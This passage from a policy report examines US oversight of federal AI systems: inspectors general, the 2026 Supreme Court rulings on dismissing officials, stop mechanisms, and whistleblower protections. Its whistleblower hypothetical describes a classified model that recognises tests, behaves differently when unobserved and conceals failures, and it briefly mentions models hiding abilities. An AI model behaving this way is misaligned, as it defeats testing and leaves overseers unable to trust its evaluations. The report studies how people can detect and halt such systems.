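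Money has been another source of pressure. In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that coordinates the inspectors general, closing it for more than a month. Several offices' websites went offline, including some that the public used to report fraud and abuse. The President's 2027 budget would give the offices in cabinet departments an average of 12 percent less than they received in 2024. Their staff shrank by an average of 10 percent in the administration's first year, and the administration projects a further 9 percent drop, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*.

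Inspectors general also issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, which cites the Partnership for Public Service. Shutdowns delayed some reports, but the Partnership's *Oversight diminished* (2026) still found a decline after a revision to account for the delays. The Partnership has criticised Trump's workforce policies, so it is not neutral, but the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service also thinks the cuts have affected at least some offices.

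### The case for working inside the agency

Defenders of the office argue that permanent staff inside an agency learn how it works and can advise its managers as well as Congress. The VA review supports this argument. Its inspectors read internal messages and meeting minutes, and officials spoke to them frankly about their priorities. The published report cites an unfinished VA guide to the chat tools that was marked "Draft/Pre-Decisional Guidance". The Energy Department used almost the same label to withhold documents from the nuclear safety board.

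The review also suggests that an inspector general's office can remain independent after its leader is dismissed. It appeared more than a year after Trump dismissed VA's inspector general, Michael Missal, and it criticised how the department had applied a White House policy, though not the policy itself.

Critics say inspectors general usually act too late. Thousands of VA staff had joined an online forum about the chat tools before the review finished, and Michigan's state auditor reported on MiDAS too late to cause the halt. Some observers also complain that inspectors general check whether an agency followed its procedures more often than whether a programme works, although an AI system with complete paperwork can still make harmful decisions.

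The most serious criticism is that inspectors general depend on the President. The rules protect an inspector general fairly well from the agency head, who cannot dismiss a department's inspector general, usually cannot block an audit, and cannot quietly divert the office's separate budget. They offer much less protection from the White House. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) noted that few inspectors general had published investigations of alleged wrongdoing by the administration in its first nine months, and suggested that fear of retribution might be one reason. Current and former staff told NOTUS that some of the new inspectors general had promoted the President in ways that violated their offices' independence. An AI project that the President personally supported would test an inspector general's independence more than a set of chat tools did.

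### Inspectors general and a standing safety board

An inspector general can warn the public faster than the nuclear safety board can under its formal procedure. The VA inspector general's office published its early warning 10 days after sending the agency a draft, whereas the board gives the Energy Secretary a month to comment on a draft recommendation. But the board's resident inspectors may notice a problem before anyone complains, while an inspector general's staff usually cover too many programmes to watch one facility every day.

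The board, made up of nuclear safety experts, has a clear advantage over inspectors general in technical skill. The law asks for inspectors general skilled in fields such as accounting, law, management or investigations, and does not mention engineering. The staff named in VA's early warning had qualifications in medicine, nursing, psychology, social work, law, business and public health. These were useful for judging risks to patients, but none listed was in computing. The team studied how VA managed the tools and took its error rates from published research. To find out whether a model was hiding its abilities, an office would need people who could test the model itself. Inspectors general can hire such specialists, though this is harder while their budgets are shrinking.

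The inspector general usually has better access, except where an agency head can invoke national security. The office also needs no quorum, so it can still issue recommendations after a single resignation.

Congress made the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the inspector general for the nuclear safety board as well. In November 2025, that office examined the board's management and computer security in some detail, but on nuclear safety its assessment mostly listed reviews that the board's own engineers had done.

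## Protection from dismissal after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

Suppose the benefits agency had a safety official with clear authority to switch off its fraud model, full access to its records and enough staff to test it. If a superior who wants the model running can dismiss that official immediately, a stop may last only until a replacement cancels it. Knowing this, the official may decide that the evidence is not yet strong enough to order a stop. Nobody outside the agency would notice, because there would be no stop order and no dismissal.

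The usual American safeguard against pressure on officials was for-cause protection, which allows an official to be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court's reasoning probably covers anyone in the executive branch who has the power to order a federal AI system to stop.

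### The rule from 1935 and its end

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to prevent unfair competition. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let the President remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt nevertheless dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who opposed his policies. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay.

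In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It held that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so the commissioners were not exercising the President's executive power. It also reasoned that someone "who holds his office only during the pleasure of another" cannot be relied on to resist that person's will. Congress later created dozens of boards with similar protection.

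In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court sided with Trump 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single President. No President can carry out the laws alone, so subordinates must exercise some of that power. Roberts reasoned that if the President cannot dismiss them, they can use it against the President's wishes while voters still hold the President responsible. He argued that the first Congress accepted the President's power to dismiss them in 1789, when it set up the first departments, and that the Court confirmed it in 1926 in *Myers v. United States*.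 The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and Roberts classed all of this as executive work. He also doubted that protected agencies are free of politics, because an agency independent of the President tends to depend more on Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, replied that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating protected commissions since 1887. She agreed that accountability matters but argued that the Constitution also values continuity and impartial administration. Presidents already had other ways to influence the FTC, such as choosing its chair and shaping its budget.

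The dissent also explains why other safeguards may fail without protection from dismissal. A president can get around a rule on party balance by dismissing every member from the other party, and can end a long term early at any time. A president could also dismiss every member of a board except its chair. The FTC had only two members left when the Court ruled.

Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power, so lawyers differ on how far the ruling extends. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), a law firm's note, predicts that the ruling will "almost certainly" end similar protections at other agencies, including the federal energy regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is slightly more cautious, describing these protections as on "precarious legal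 footing".

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result the same day in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents from before she joined the bank. The Court refused, by five votes to four, to let him remove her while the lawsuit continued.

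The majority held that Trump should first have explained the evidence, given Cook a way to respond and set a deadline for her response. It also held that "cause" must be substantial and show that a governor is unfit for the job. A president's wish for a "more congenial" replacement is not enough. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify dismissal.

Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, explained that easy dismissal does harm even before anyone is fired. If any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a Federal Reserve governor would know it and take it into account when voting. The same is true of an official deciding whether to halt an AI system. But the Federal Reserve's exception rests on its history as well as its need for independence. Roberts traced the bank to two national banks that early Congresses deliberately kept outside presidential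 control, and no AI safety body has a comparable history.

Congress probably could not avoid the problem by giving the Federal Reserve authority over government AI. The Court said expressly that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

*Cook* shows that effective protection requires a demanding definition of cause, a chance for the official to reply, and a court that can keep them in post during the lawsuit. The inspectors general dismissed in 2025 did not get a court order keeping them in post while they sued.

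### Which AI overseers a president could dismiss

No court has ruled on a board with binding power to halt federal AI systems. Such a board would give orders only to the government, while the FTC gives orders to private companies. The board's defenders could cite that difference, but it probably weakens their case for protection from dismissal, because the board would be deciding how the President's own departments do their work.

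Protection from dismissal would be hardest to justify for officials who can halt military systems. Even Sotomayor accepted that courts could intervene if Congress prevented a president from carrying out constitutional functions in areas such as war. An official with the power to switch off the Maven targeting software during a military campaign might therefore have been open to dismissal under the 1935 rule too.

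If Congress created a board whose members were protected from dismissal anyway, the result could be worse than having no board. When the Court has found a removal rule unconstitutional, it has usually struck out that rule and left the agency's powers in place. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not decide whether to do the same for the FTC. An AI board could therefore keep its power to approve restarts while the President gained control of its members. The drafters could reduce this risk by specifying what happens if the Court strikes down the protection, for example that halted systems stay off until Congress makes a new arrangement.

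An advisory board has a better argument for protection from dismissal, though the argument could still fail. The U.S. Supreme Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, and said that Congress may create independent agencies to help it carry out its own functions. The Court distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform, which may merely assist Congress.

The nuclear safety board fits this description only in part. It mainly advises the Energy Secretary, not Congress, and the statute on GovInfo places it "in the executive branch". Its power to impose reporting requirements could also count against it. Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the bodies the ruling may affect, so a focus on investigation may not protect a body from the ruling.

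The nuclear board's law allows no more than three members from one party, requires members to have expertise, and sets five-year terms. None of these provisions stops a president from dismissing a member. Only a rule allowing dismissal solely for cause could do that, and such a rule would now be open to challenge. The President could therefore probably dismiss members at will, but this is an inference, because the Court has not considered a body of this kind.

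Inspectors general appointed by the President had no for-cause protection before the ruling, so they lost none. But the ruling may weaken the requirement that the President give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before dismissing one. A president could argue that a month's delay is incompatible with dismissal at will, while Congress could reply that the President still makes the final choice. The Court did not address this question.

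Agency heads appoint many of the other inspectors general. These are probably "inferior officers", meaning officials with limited authority who work under a more senior official. In 1886 and 1988, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of certain inferior officers. *Slaughter* did not overrule those decisions, though Congressional Research Service lawyers think its reasoning puts them in doubt.

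Those two decisions may offer the best remaining way to protect someone with stop authority from dismissal. Congress could have a department head appoint an AI safety officer whose only power is to halt a system under conditions listed in the law. The narrower the officer's duties, the more the officer resembles the inferior officers whom the Court has allowed Congress to protect. But an inferior officer has a superior, who may want the system running. A superior who can cancel the halt order has little reason to dismiss the officer, so protection from dismissal alone would not keep the system halted.

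The engineers who test a model and the technicians who shut it down may also need protection. Law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that *Slaughter* could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. That would go well beyond what the Court decided, but Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that a 2026 rule had already moved tens of thousands more federal posts into a category without the usual safeguards against dismissal.

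| Overseer | What is settled | What probably follows |
|---|---|---|
| FTC commissioner | The President may dismiss at will | The same applies at most similar commissions |
| Federal Reserve governor | Dismissal needs cause, notice and a chance to reply | The exception does not extend to AI oversight |
| Board that can halt federal AI | No ruling | The President may dismiss its members at will |
| Board that only advises an agency | No ruling | Any for-cause protection is doubtful |
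| Inspector general appointed by the President | The law requires notice and reasons, but no specific cause | A president may challenge the notice rule |
| Safety officer appointed by a department head | Older rulings allow some protection | Protection may survive if the duties are narrow |

The ruling concerns the President's powers, so it does not prevent a state from protecting its own reviewers. Michigan could give tenure to an official who oversees its unemployment software, if the state's constitution allows it. The ruling also does not directly affect people employed by contractors at the national laboratories.

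### Substitutes for tenure

A fixed term may make a president hesitate to dismiss an official, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) concluded in March that it cannot by itself prevent a dismissal. The *Cook* opinion describes such a term as the maximum time an official may serve, not a guaranteed minimum. Requiring expertise is more useful because it limits the choice of replacement. If the law requires experience in testing AI models, a president who dismisses an engineer cannot lawfully replace them with a campaign aide who lacks it. However, the Senate would have to take the requirement seriously, and a qualified replacement can still be willing to do what the president wants.

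Party balance does little if the members left after a dismissal can act alone, so it works better with a voting rule. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority, which on many boards would mean at least one vote from the minority party. For AI, this rule should apply to restarting a system, not to stopping it. If four of five members had to approve a restart, a president who dismissed two of them would leave too few to approve it, and the system would stay off.

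This quorum rule makes dismissal useless for restarting a system, which may be nearly as good as forbidding dismissal. The rule works only if the President cannot install temporary members, and only for a system that is already off or must have its permission to run renewed regularly. As with any quorum rule, senators could also keep a useful system off by blocking nominees.

In 2025, Trump ignored the rule that a president must give Congress notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general. A stronger rule would preserve the official's access to records and buildings during the notice period and require courts to enforce the rule quickly. Even then, Congress would learn of the dismissal earlier but could not stop it.

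If the law requires a reviewer to publish a stop order and the evidence for it on signing the order, the evidence stays public even if the reviewer is then dismissed. The dismissal might even draw attention to it. But a president who learns that a reviewer is working on a critical report can dismiss the reviewer before it is finished. Requiring test results to be published regularly, on dates fixed by law, would make it harder to suppress findings this way, because the results would appear whoever held the post. These publication rules would not help much with classified systems.

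An automatic stop depends less on officials' courage. Congress could, for example, require the benefits agency to check a random sample of frozen payments every week and suspend all automatic freezes if more than 5 percent were wrong. Michigan's MiDAS software would have exceeded that limit almost immediately. Such a law would bind even a President with full power to dismiss the people who apply it.

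Someone still has to draw the sample and decide what counts as an error, and the President could dismiss that person too. The threshold should therefore rest on something outsiders can check, such as the number of freezes reversed on appeal. But an agency could keep that number low by making appeals difficult. Thresholds suit repeated, countable decisions like these, but they are much harder to write for an AI agent that might do serious harm once, in a way nobody listed in advance.

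Congress could also make funding depend on safety. Gorsuch named control of appropriations as the most notable tool Congress still has. A budget law could forbid spending on a system after 30 September unless a named official certifies that it has passed specified tests. A president could dismiss an official who refused to sign, but someone else would still have to sign and would be answerable for a false certificate. Attaching the test results would make a false one easier to expose.

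A lapse in funding may only delay some research if it stops a scientific model, but it could leave people unpaid if it stops a benefits system. The law would have to keep paying for manual work while the automated system was off. Congress would also have to avoid extending the deadline every year, because routine extensions would turn the certificate into a formality.

### What Congress and the courts can do themselves

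If presidents can dismiss the reviewers, Congress might prefer to keep the power to halt an AI system for itself. Two older rulings bar the simplest ways of doing so.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let a single house of Congress override an executive decision. Congress had put nearly 300 such provisions into law over 50 years. The Court held that to override such a decision, both houses must pass a measure and send it to the President. A law therefore cannot let the House of Representatives or a committee, acting alone, order an agency to switch off an AI system.

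Congress can give a power away by simple majority, but to recover it, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the President could veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch described this as a ratchet. Congress is therefore in the best position to set conditions for halting an AI system before the system is built, while the President still needs Congress to vote for its funding.

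The other limit comes from *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A budget law let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office (GAO), determine spending cuts that the President then had to order. The Court struck this down because Congress could remove the Comptroller General, and Congress may not control an official who carries out the law.

GAO could still be a good place for an AI reviewer that has no power to halt systems. The President cannot dismiss GAO's head, and *Slaughter* accepts that Congress may have independent bodies to assist it. GAO could employ people to test models, inspect logs and publish their findings. It could not order a halt, and a law that automatically shut down a system after an adverse GAO finding would closely resemble the one the Court rejected. GAO's reviewers could also be refused access, as the nuclear safety board was.

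Judges have the protection from dismissal that the other overseers lack. Congress could require an agency to get a court's permission before restarting a system that had caused serious harm. This would be new, and judges might object that licensing machines falls outside their role of deciding disputes. They might be especially reluctant to second-guess a military commander.

The president could probably dismiss at will a reviewer with the power to take an agency to court, because in *Slaughter* Chief Justice Roberts treated suing on behalf of the United States as a core executive power. Giving the people harmed by a system a clear right to sue avoids this problem. A specialised court might hear such cases faster than an ordinary one and understand the technology better. But the Supreme Court left open whether the judges of existing specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, can be protected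 from dismissal.

### The democratic objection

Roberts's argument about accountability deserves particular weight when the government runs the system. Voters choose a President partly to run public services. If an unelected official who cannot be dismissed switches off a benefits system, claimants may go unpaid, and voters have no one to punish for it. The official might be mistaken, overcautious or opposed to the programme. An official independent of the President may also come to depend on a few members of Congress who have their own reasons for wanting a programme stopped.

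For-cause protection answers only part of this objection. It lets a president dismiss an official who neglects the job, but not one who is diligent but has poor judgment. The official's power therefore needs limits. A stop order could expire after two weeks unless a separate panel renewed it, and the official could be required to publish the reasons for it and consider the harm that stopping the system would do. Limiting the official to halting or narrowing a system, with no say over what replaced it, would also help.

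Elections are also a weak check because voters cannot punish a President for a fault in a classified system they never hear about, and a harmful model can do its damage long before the next election. Gorsuch, although he voted with the majority, wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". He was concerned about the amount of legislative and judicial power now under the President's control, but the point applies to safety too. The case for an overseer whom the President cannot easily dismiss is strongest where secrecy or speed prevents voters from reacting.

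In Britain, the legal obstacle would be much smaller, because Parliament can restrict the dismissal of an official by ordinary law. Sotomayor notes in her dissent that Parliament often limited the Crown's power to remove even senior royal officers. A British law could give an AI reviewer's post to a senior judge and require a vote in Parliament before anyone removed that judge. Congress could not require such a vote, because *Myers* struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the President could dismiss a postmaster. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons would usually win the vote there, but it would first have to defend the dismissal in public.

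## Whistleblower channels: who may tell whom, and what protects them

When a supervisor does not pass on a warning about an AI system, the engineer, tester or caseworker who saw the fault has to take it to someone else. A report of wrongdoing or danger is called a protected disclosure if the law forbids retaliation for it. The United States has no single law on such disclosures, so an agency employee and a contractor's employee who find the same fault in the same model can have different rights.

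### Five kinds of worker

Civil servants have the widest choice of whom to tell. Section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of a breach of a law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may take unclassified information to anyone, including a journalist, unless a statute forbids its release. Classified information must go to an authorised recipient, such as an inspector general. The caseworker in the benefits example could tell a newspaper that the fraud model was freezing payments to people who had moved, but could not hand over claimants' files.

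The Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency, investigates retaliation against civil servants. It can ask an agency to reverse a dismissal and, if the agency refuses, take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals and can order reinstatement with back pay. An employee can go to the board directly if the Special Counsel has not acted within 120 days. The Special Counsel also receives whistleblowers' warnings, and if one seems substantially likely to be right, it can require the agency head to investigate and report back in writing. The agency therefore investigates its own system, but the President and Congress receive the report.

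The 2013 defence act gave contractors' employees similar protection on a trial basis, and Congress made it permanent in 2016, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts. The law, section 4712 of title 41, covers the same kind of danger, along with wrongdoing connected to a federal contract or grant. It protects only reports made to listed recipients, who do not include journalists. The agency's inspector general investigates any retaliation, and the agency head decides whether to order a remedy. If the agency head refuses, or 210 days pass without a decision, the worker can sue the employer before a jury.

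This protection is weaker where the government is the customer. An agency official who dislikes a contractor's engineer can press the company to remove them, and current law excuses a company that follows a binding order from an official with the authority to give it. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would cover reprisals that a federal employee orders. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that members of both parties supported the bill in the House on 30 November 2026 and it carried on a voice vote, but its floor manager then objected that a quorum was missing, which postponed the decision. Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) notes that the House took up an amended text of the Senate's bill. The Senate would therefore still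 have to agree to the changes before this Congress ends in January.

Workers at the national laboratories are mostly contractors' employees, so the same law covers them. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gives those who raise nuclear safety concerns a second route. They can complain of retaliation to the Labor Department and go to federal court if the department has not decided within a year. The act does not cover concerns about an AI model that are unrelated to nuclear safety.

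Intelligence employees and contractors have the shortest list of recipients: their superiors, the agency head, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence and the congressional intelligence committees. An inspector general investigates retaliation, and a panel under the intelligence community's inspector general can review the outcome. The panel makes a recommendation to the agency head, and the employee generally has no right to sue.

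Employees of the companies that build the models have the least certain protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law usually protects private-sector employees only when they report specific forms of wrongdoing, and most warnings about AI safety do not fit these. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. California's SB 53 protects some AI safety disclosures, but only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. If the company has a federal contract, the contractor law probably covers its staff too, provided they report to a listed recipient.

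| Worker | What they may report | To whom | Who investigates retaliation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | Law-breaking, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, substantial and specific danger | Anyone, if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release | Office of Special Counsel | Merit Board can order reinstatement and back pay |
| Contractor's employee | The same danger, and wrongdoing connected to a federal contract | Congress, inspectors general, GAO, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, the employer's own investigators | The agency's inspector general | Order from the agency head, or a lawsuit with a jury |
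| Laboratory worker | As for other contractors, plus breaches of nuclear safety law | As for other contractors; nuclear concerns also to the department or the employer | Inspector general, or the Labor Department for nuclear safety | As for other contractors, or reinstatement and damages through the Labor Department or a court |
| Intelligence employee or contractor | Law-breaking, mismanagement, waste, abuse, substantial and specific danger | Superiors, agency head, inspectors general, Director of National Intelligence, intelligence committees | An inspector general, with review by a panel | Decision by the agency head |
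| Model supplier's employee | Depends on the state, and on whether the company has a federal contract | Depends on the law that applies | Depends on the law that applies | Depends on the law that applies |

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is not on the contractor law's list. If Congress created a similar reviewer for AI, it would have to add the new body to the list, or contractors' employees might risk their jobs by talking to it.

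### A cleared contractor and a classified model

An engineer employed by the contractor that runs an Energy Department national laboratory might test a classified model. The model passes, but the engineer finds signs in its logs that it recognised the test and behaves differently when nobody appears to be checking. The engineer believes the model is concealing failures, and the laboratory is due to deliver it in six weeks.

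The engineer can first report to a laboratory manager whose job includes investigating such problems. The law protects that report, and no classified material has to leave the building. The report may still stall if the manager honestly believes the same log shows a software bug.

The next recipient is a department official who oversees the laboratory's contract. This route is the most useful if it works, because the contracting officer can halt the work, but the official belongs to the department that is waiting for the model.

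The department's inspector general is more independent, and the Secretary of Energy cannot block the investigation. But the VA inspector general took 93 days to publish an early warning about chat tools, more than twice the six weeks available here, and that team did not have to test a model. Unless the Energy inspector general's staff persuade the laboratory to wait, the model will be in use before they report.

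The engineer can also go to Congress. The contractor law protects a report to any member or to a committee's representative, but it does not give anyone the right to reveal classified information. The engineer would have to find a committee with cleared staff, tell the staff in general terms that a programme has a testing problem, and give the details only in a secure room. The committee could then question the Secretary, but it could not order a halt.

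The contractor law doesn't apply if the laboratory is building the model for an intelligence agency, which could include the Energy Department's own intelligence office, because the law excludes disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies. The engineer would have to use the intelligence rules instead, which include a quick procedure for an "urgent concern". An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

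On paper, that gets a warning to Congress in three weeks. But in 2019, the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, and the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress learned that the complaint existed because the inspector general told the committees. An agency could similarly argue that a doubtful test result is a technical matter and not an urgent concern.

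Withdrawing the engineer's security clearance can end the complaint without a dismissal, because the engineer can then no longer enter the building or see the model. Courts generally refuse to review the merits of such a decision. The law forbids withdrawing a clearance in retaliation, but the engineer can appeal only within the executive branch. Giving the logs to a journalist would bring no protection and could lead to prosecution.

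Whoever receives the report will need someone with access to the model and the skill to repeat the test. The engineer can make the test easier to repeat by recording what it was, the exact model version and where the logs are stored. A general statement that the model seems deceptive would give an investigator very little to check.

### "Substantial and specific danger"

Most of these laws include the danger standard. Employees need only a belief that a reasonable person with the same information could share, not proof of the danger. The words "substantial" and "specific" make the standard harder to meet because they exclude remote or vague dangers.

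The best-known case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, who told the Washington Post in 2003 that her force was too small to keep parks and parkways safe. Her superiors dismissed her in 2004. In her case, the federal appeals court considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read the standard as requiring a disaster. In January 2011, more than six years after her dismissal, the Merit Board ordered her reinstatement.

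An uncertain AI risk does well on seriousness but badly on likelihood and timing. A model that conceals its failures might cause grave harm, but nobody can say how likely that is or when it would happen. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a worker on a government AGI project might find it hard to establish a specific danger because experts disagree so widely about the risks. The harm from the benefits model is certain and already happening, but lost money is not obviously a danger to health or safety.

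Both workers may have a better argument, one that doesn't require them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The caseworker can report that the agency is withholding payments people are legally entitled to. The engineer can report that the laboratory is about to certify test results it has reason to doubt, which may breach its contract. Precise testing rules therefore protect whistleblowers as well as the public. If a contract required the laboratory to report every sign that a model had recognised a test, failing to report one would be a clear violation.

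Without such a rule, an agency can defend itself by calling the matter a policy choice, because Section 2302 does not protect mere disagreement with a lawful policy decision. Vought's memorandum lets an official accept in writing the risk of an AI use, and an agency could argue that someone who objects afterwards is only disputing the official's judgment.

One proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse cites would protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. Current law already requires a reasonable belief, but the proposal would change what that belief must be about. An engineer who thought there was a 2 percent chance that a model was hiding a dangerous ability might not be protected now, because the danger is unlikely and has no specific date. Under the proposal, the engineer would need only good reason to think that telling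 an inspector general would reduce the risk.

The objection is that this test excludes very little, because almost any disclosure about a powerful model might reduce the risk slightly. Someone about to lose a job for poor work could file a weak complaint to delay the dismissal, and a determined opponent of a programme could overwhelm its managers with complaints. Because investigators have limited time, weak claims would also delay strong ones. Hastings-Woodhouse raises a related worry that if staff had the power to pause training, a saboteur could abuse it in the name of safety.

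The objection is weaker for disclosures than for pauses, because a disclosure doesn't stop anything by itself. An agency can also still dismiss a whistleblower for poor performance if it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the disclosure. But that standard is demanding, and managers may avoid a justified dismissal to escape the dispute. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the looser test only to reports made to inspectors general, cleared congressional staff or an official AI reviewer, and keeping the present test for disclosures to the public.

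### Formal dissent

An engineer who thinks colleagues have misread a test may not want to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Several agencies have dissent procedures for such cases. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes procedures that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that try to resolve it. The second type is more common where disputes are technical, as most disputes about an AI model would be.

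Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions, an employee can submit a written opinion, for example that a safety system in a power station could fail. A panel of three reviews it. The members should know the subject and, where possible, work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can suggest names for one of the places. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides, and the employee can appeal. An employee who wants to stay anonymous can have a surrogate present the case.

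In one of the best-known opinions, Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon power station in California, argued in 2013 that the reactors no longer met the earthquake requirements in their licence and should not run until the owner had shown they were safe. The panel disagreed, and the commission's top staff official rejected his appeal in September 2014. Peck got a reasoned answer from people who understood the question, which is more than most whistleblowers get. But the station ran throughout, because filing an opinion does not suspend anything while the panel works.

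Evidence on retaliation is thin. Most agencies forbid it, but Hastings-Woodhouse reports that it has occasionally happened and that fear of it has often deterred people from using dissent channels. Because people who stay silent leave no record, the number of opinions filed is a poor guide to how many people had doubts. Legal uncertainty may add to the fear. The Office of Special Counsel has called the question of whether whistleblower law covers the use of a dissent channel "untested". An opinion that describes a substantial and specific danger has a good claim to protection, but many technical objections would not meet that standard. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wants Congress to write dissent channels into the statute.

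Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar panel for a government AGI project, open to contractors and drawn from an internal audit team. The nuclear commission regulates power stations but does not own them, so its panel members lose nothing if the employee is right. In an AI project, however, everyone on the panel might work for the organisation that wanted the model. A surrogate would also do less to hide the employee's identity. A nuclear design may have hundreds of reviewers, but if only two people ran a particular AI test, managers would know at once who had objected.

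### Hanford and Pantex

Two cases from the nuclear weapons complex show what happens when workers take a concern to an outside reviewer.

Walter Tamosaitis, who worked for the subcontractor URS, managed research for a plant the Energy Department was building at Hanford to turn radioactive tank waste into glass. In mid-2010 he warned that the plant's mixing system might leave heavy particles at the bottom of its vessels, where plutonium could collect and flammable hydrogen could build up. The main contractor, Bechtel, was about to declare the mixing question closed. Within days managers removed Tamosaitis from the project, and he then spent much of his time in a basement office with little to do.

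That July he wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which opened a formal investigation. In June 2011 the board issued Recommendation 2011-1, which addressed the plant's safety culture rather than its mixers. It found that managers at the department and the contractor had suppressed technical dissent. It asked the Secretary of Energy to take charge of correcting the safety culture and to find out whether other sites had the same problem. The Secretary accepted the recommendation. In 2012 the department halted construction of the building with the most serious technical problems, partly because the mixing problem was still unresolved.

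The board could do nothing about his job. Tamosaitis had complained to the Labor Department, which did not decide within a year, so he sued. URS laid him off in October 2013. A trial judge dismissed the lawsuit, an appeals court revived it in 2014, and the company that had since bought URS settled for $4.1 million in August 2015. His warning had led to a federal recommendation in less than a year, but he waited five years for compensation. Colleagues who watched this would have learned that he was right to worry about the mixers, and that he lost his job and spent years in litigation after saying so.

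The workers at the Pantex weapons plant raised a concern about paperwork and manufacturing, specifically the quality checks on components that keep a nuclear explosive safe while staff work on it. A part with a false or missing inspection record looks the same as a good one, so an outside inspector could easily miss the problem. The board investigated formally and sent the results to the department on 17 October 2025, the day before Thomas Summers's departure left the board with one member. It proposed 19 improvements and called five the most important.

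The board gave the department 180 days, until 15 April 2026, to reply with a report and a briefing. The department had provided neither by that date, according to the letter DNFSB sent the Secretary two weeks later. The letter does not name the workers, which may have protected them better than any statute. Anonymity was possible because many people at a weapons plant handle such components.

Workers' reports matter more when an operator withholds documents, because staff still know what they have seen even if a department closes a database. The department's March 2026 instructions to withhold drafts from the board may still discourage staff from reporting. Someone at Pantex who wanted to show the board a draft inspection report would have to wonder whether doing so was a protected disclosure or a breach of instructions.

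### The offices that enforce the protection

Civil servants depend on the Special Counsel and the Merit Board, and both lost their leaders in 2025. President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, who was serving a five-year term. Dellinger sued, won at first, and challenged the mass dismissal of recently hired staff while still in office. He left after an appeals court declined to keep him in office during the lawsuit. His former office then changed sides in cases before the Merit Board, according to The Hill.

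Paul Ingrassia, the first nominee to replace Dellinger, withdrew amid Senate opposition. Trump then chose Charles Baldis, an agency official and former counsel to Senator Chuck Grassley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nominates Baldis to Replace Fired US Special Counsel* (2026). The Senate confirmed Baldis in August 2026 in a 51–47 vote on a group of nominees.

The same vote made James Woodruff chairman of the Merit Board. FEDmanager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies* reports that both current members are Republicans and that the third seat is empty. The law allows no more than two members from one party, and Trump had dismissed a Democrat, Cathy Harris. Woodruff's arrival in October 2025 restored the board's quorum, according to FEDmanager's *MSPB Quorum Restored after Confirmation of James Woodruff*, but the board would lose it again if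 either member resigned.

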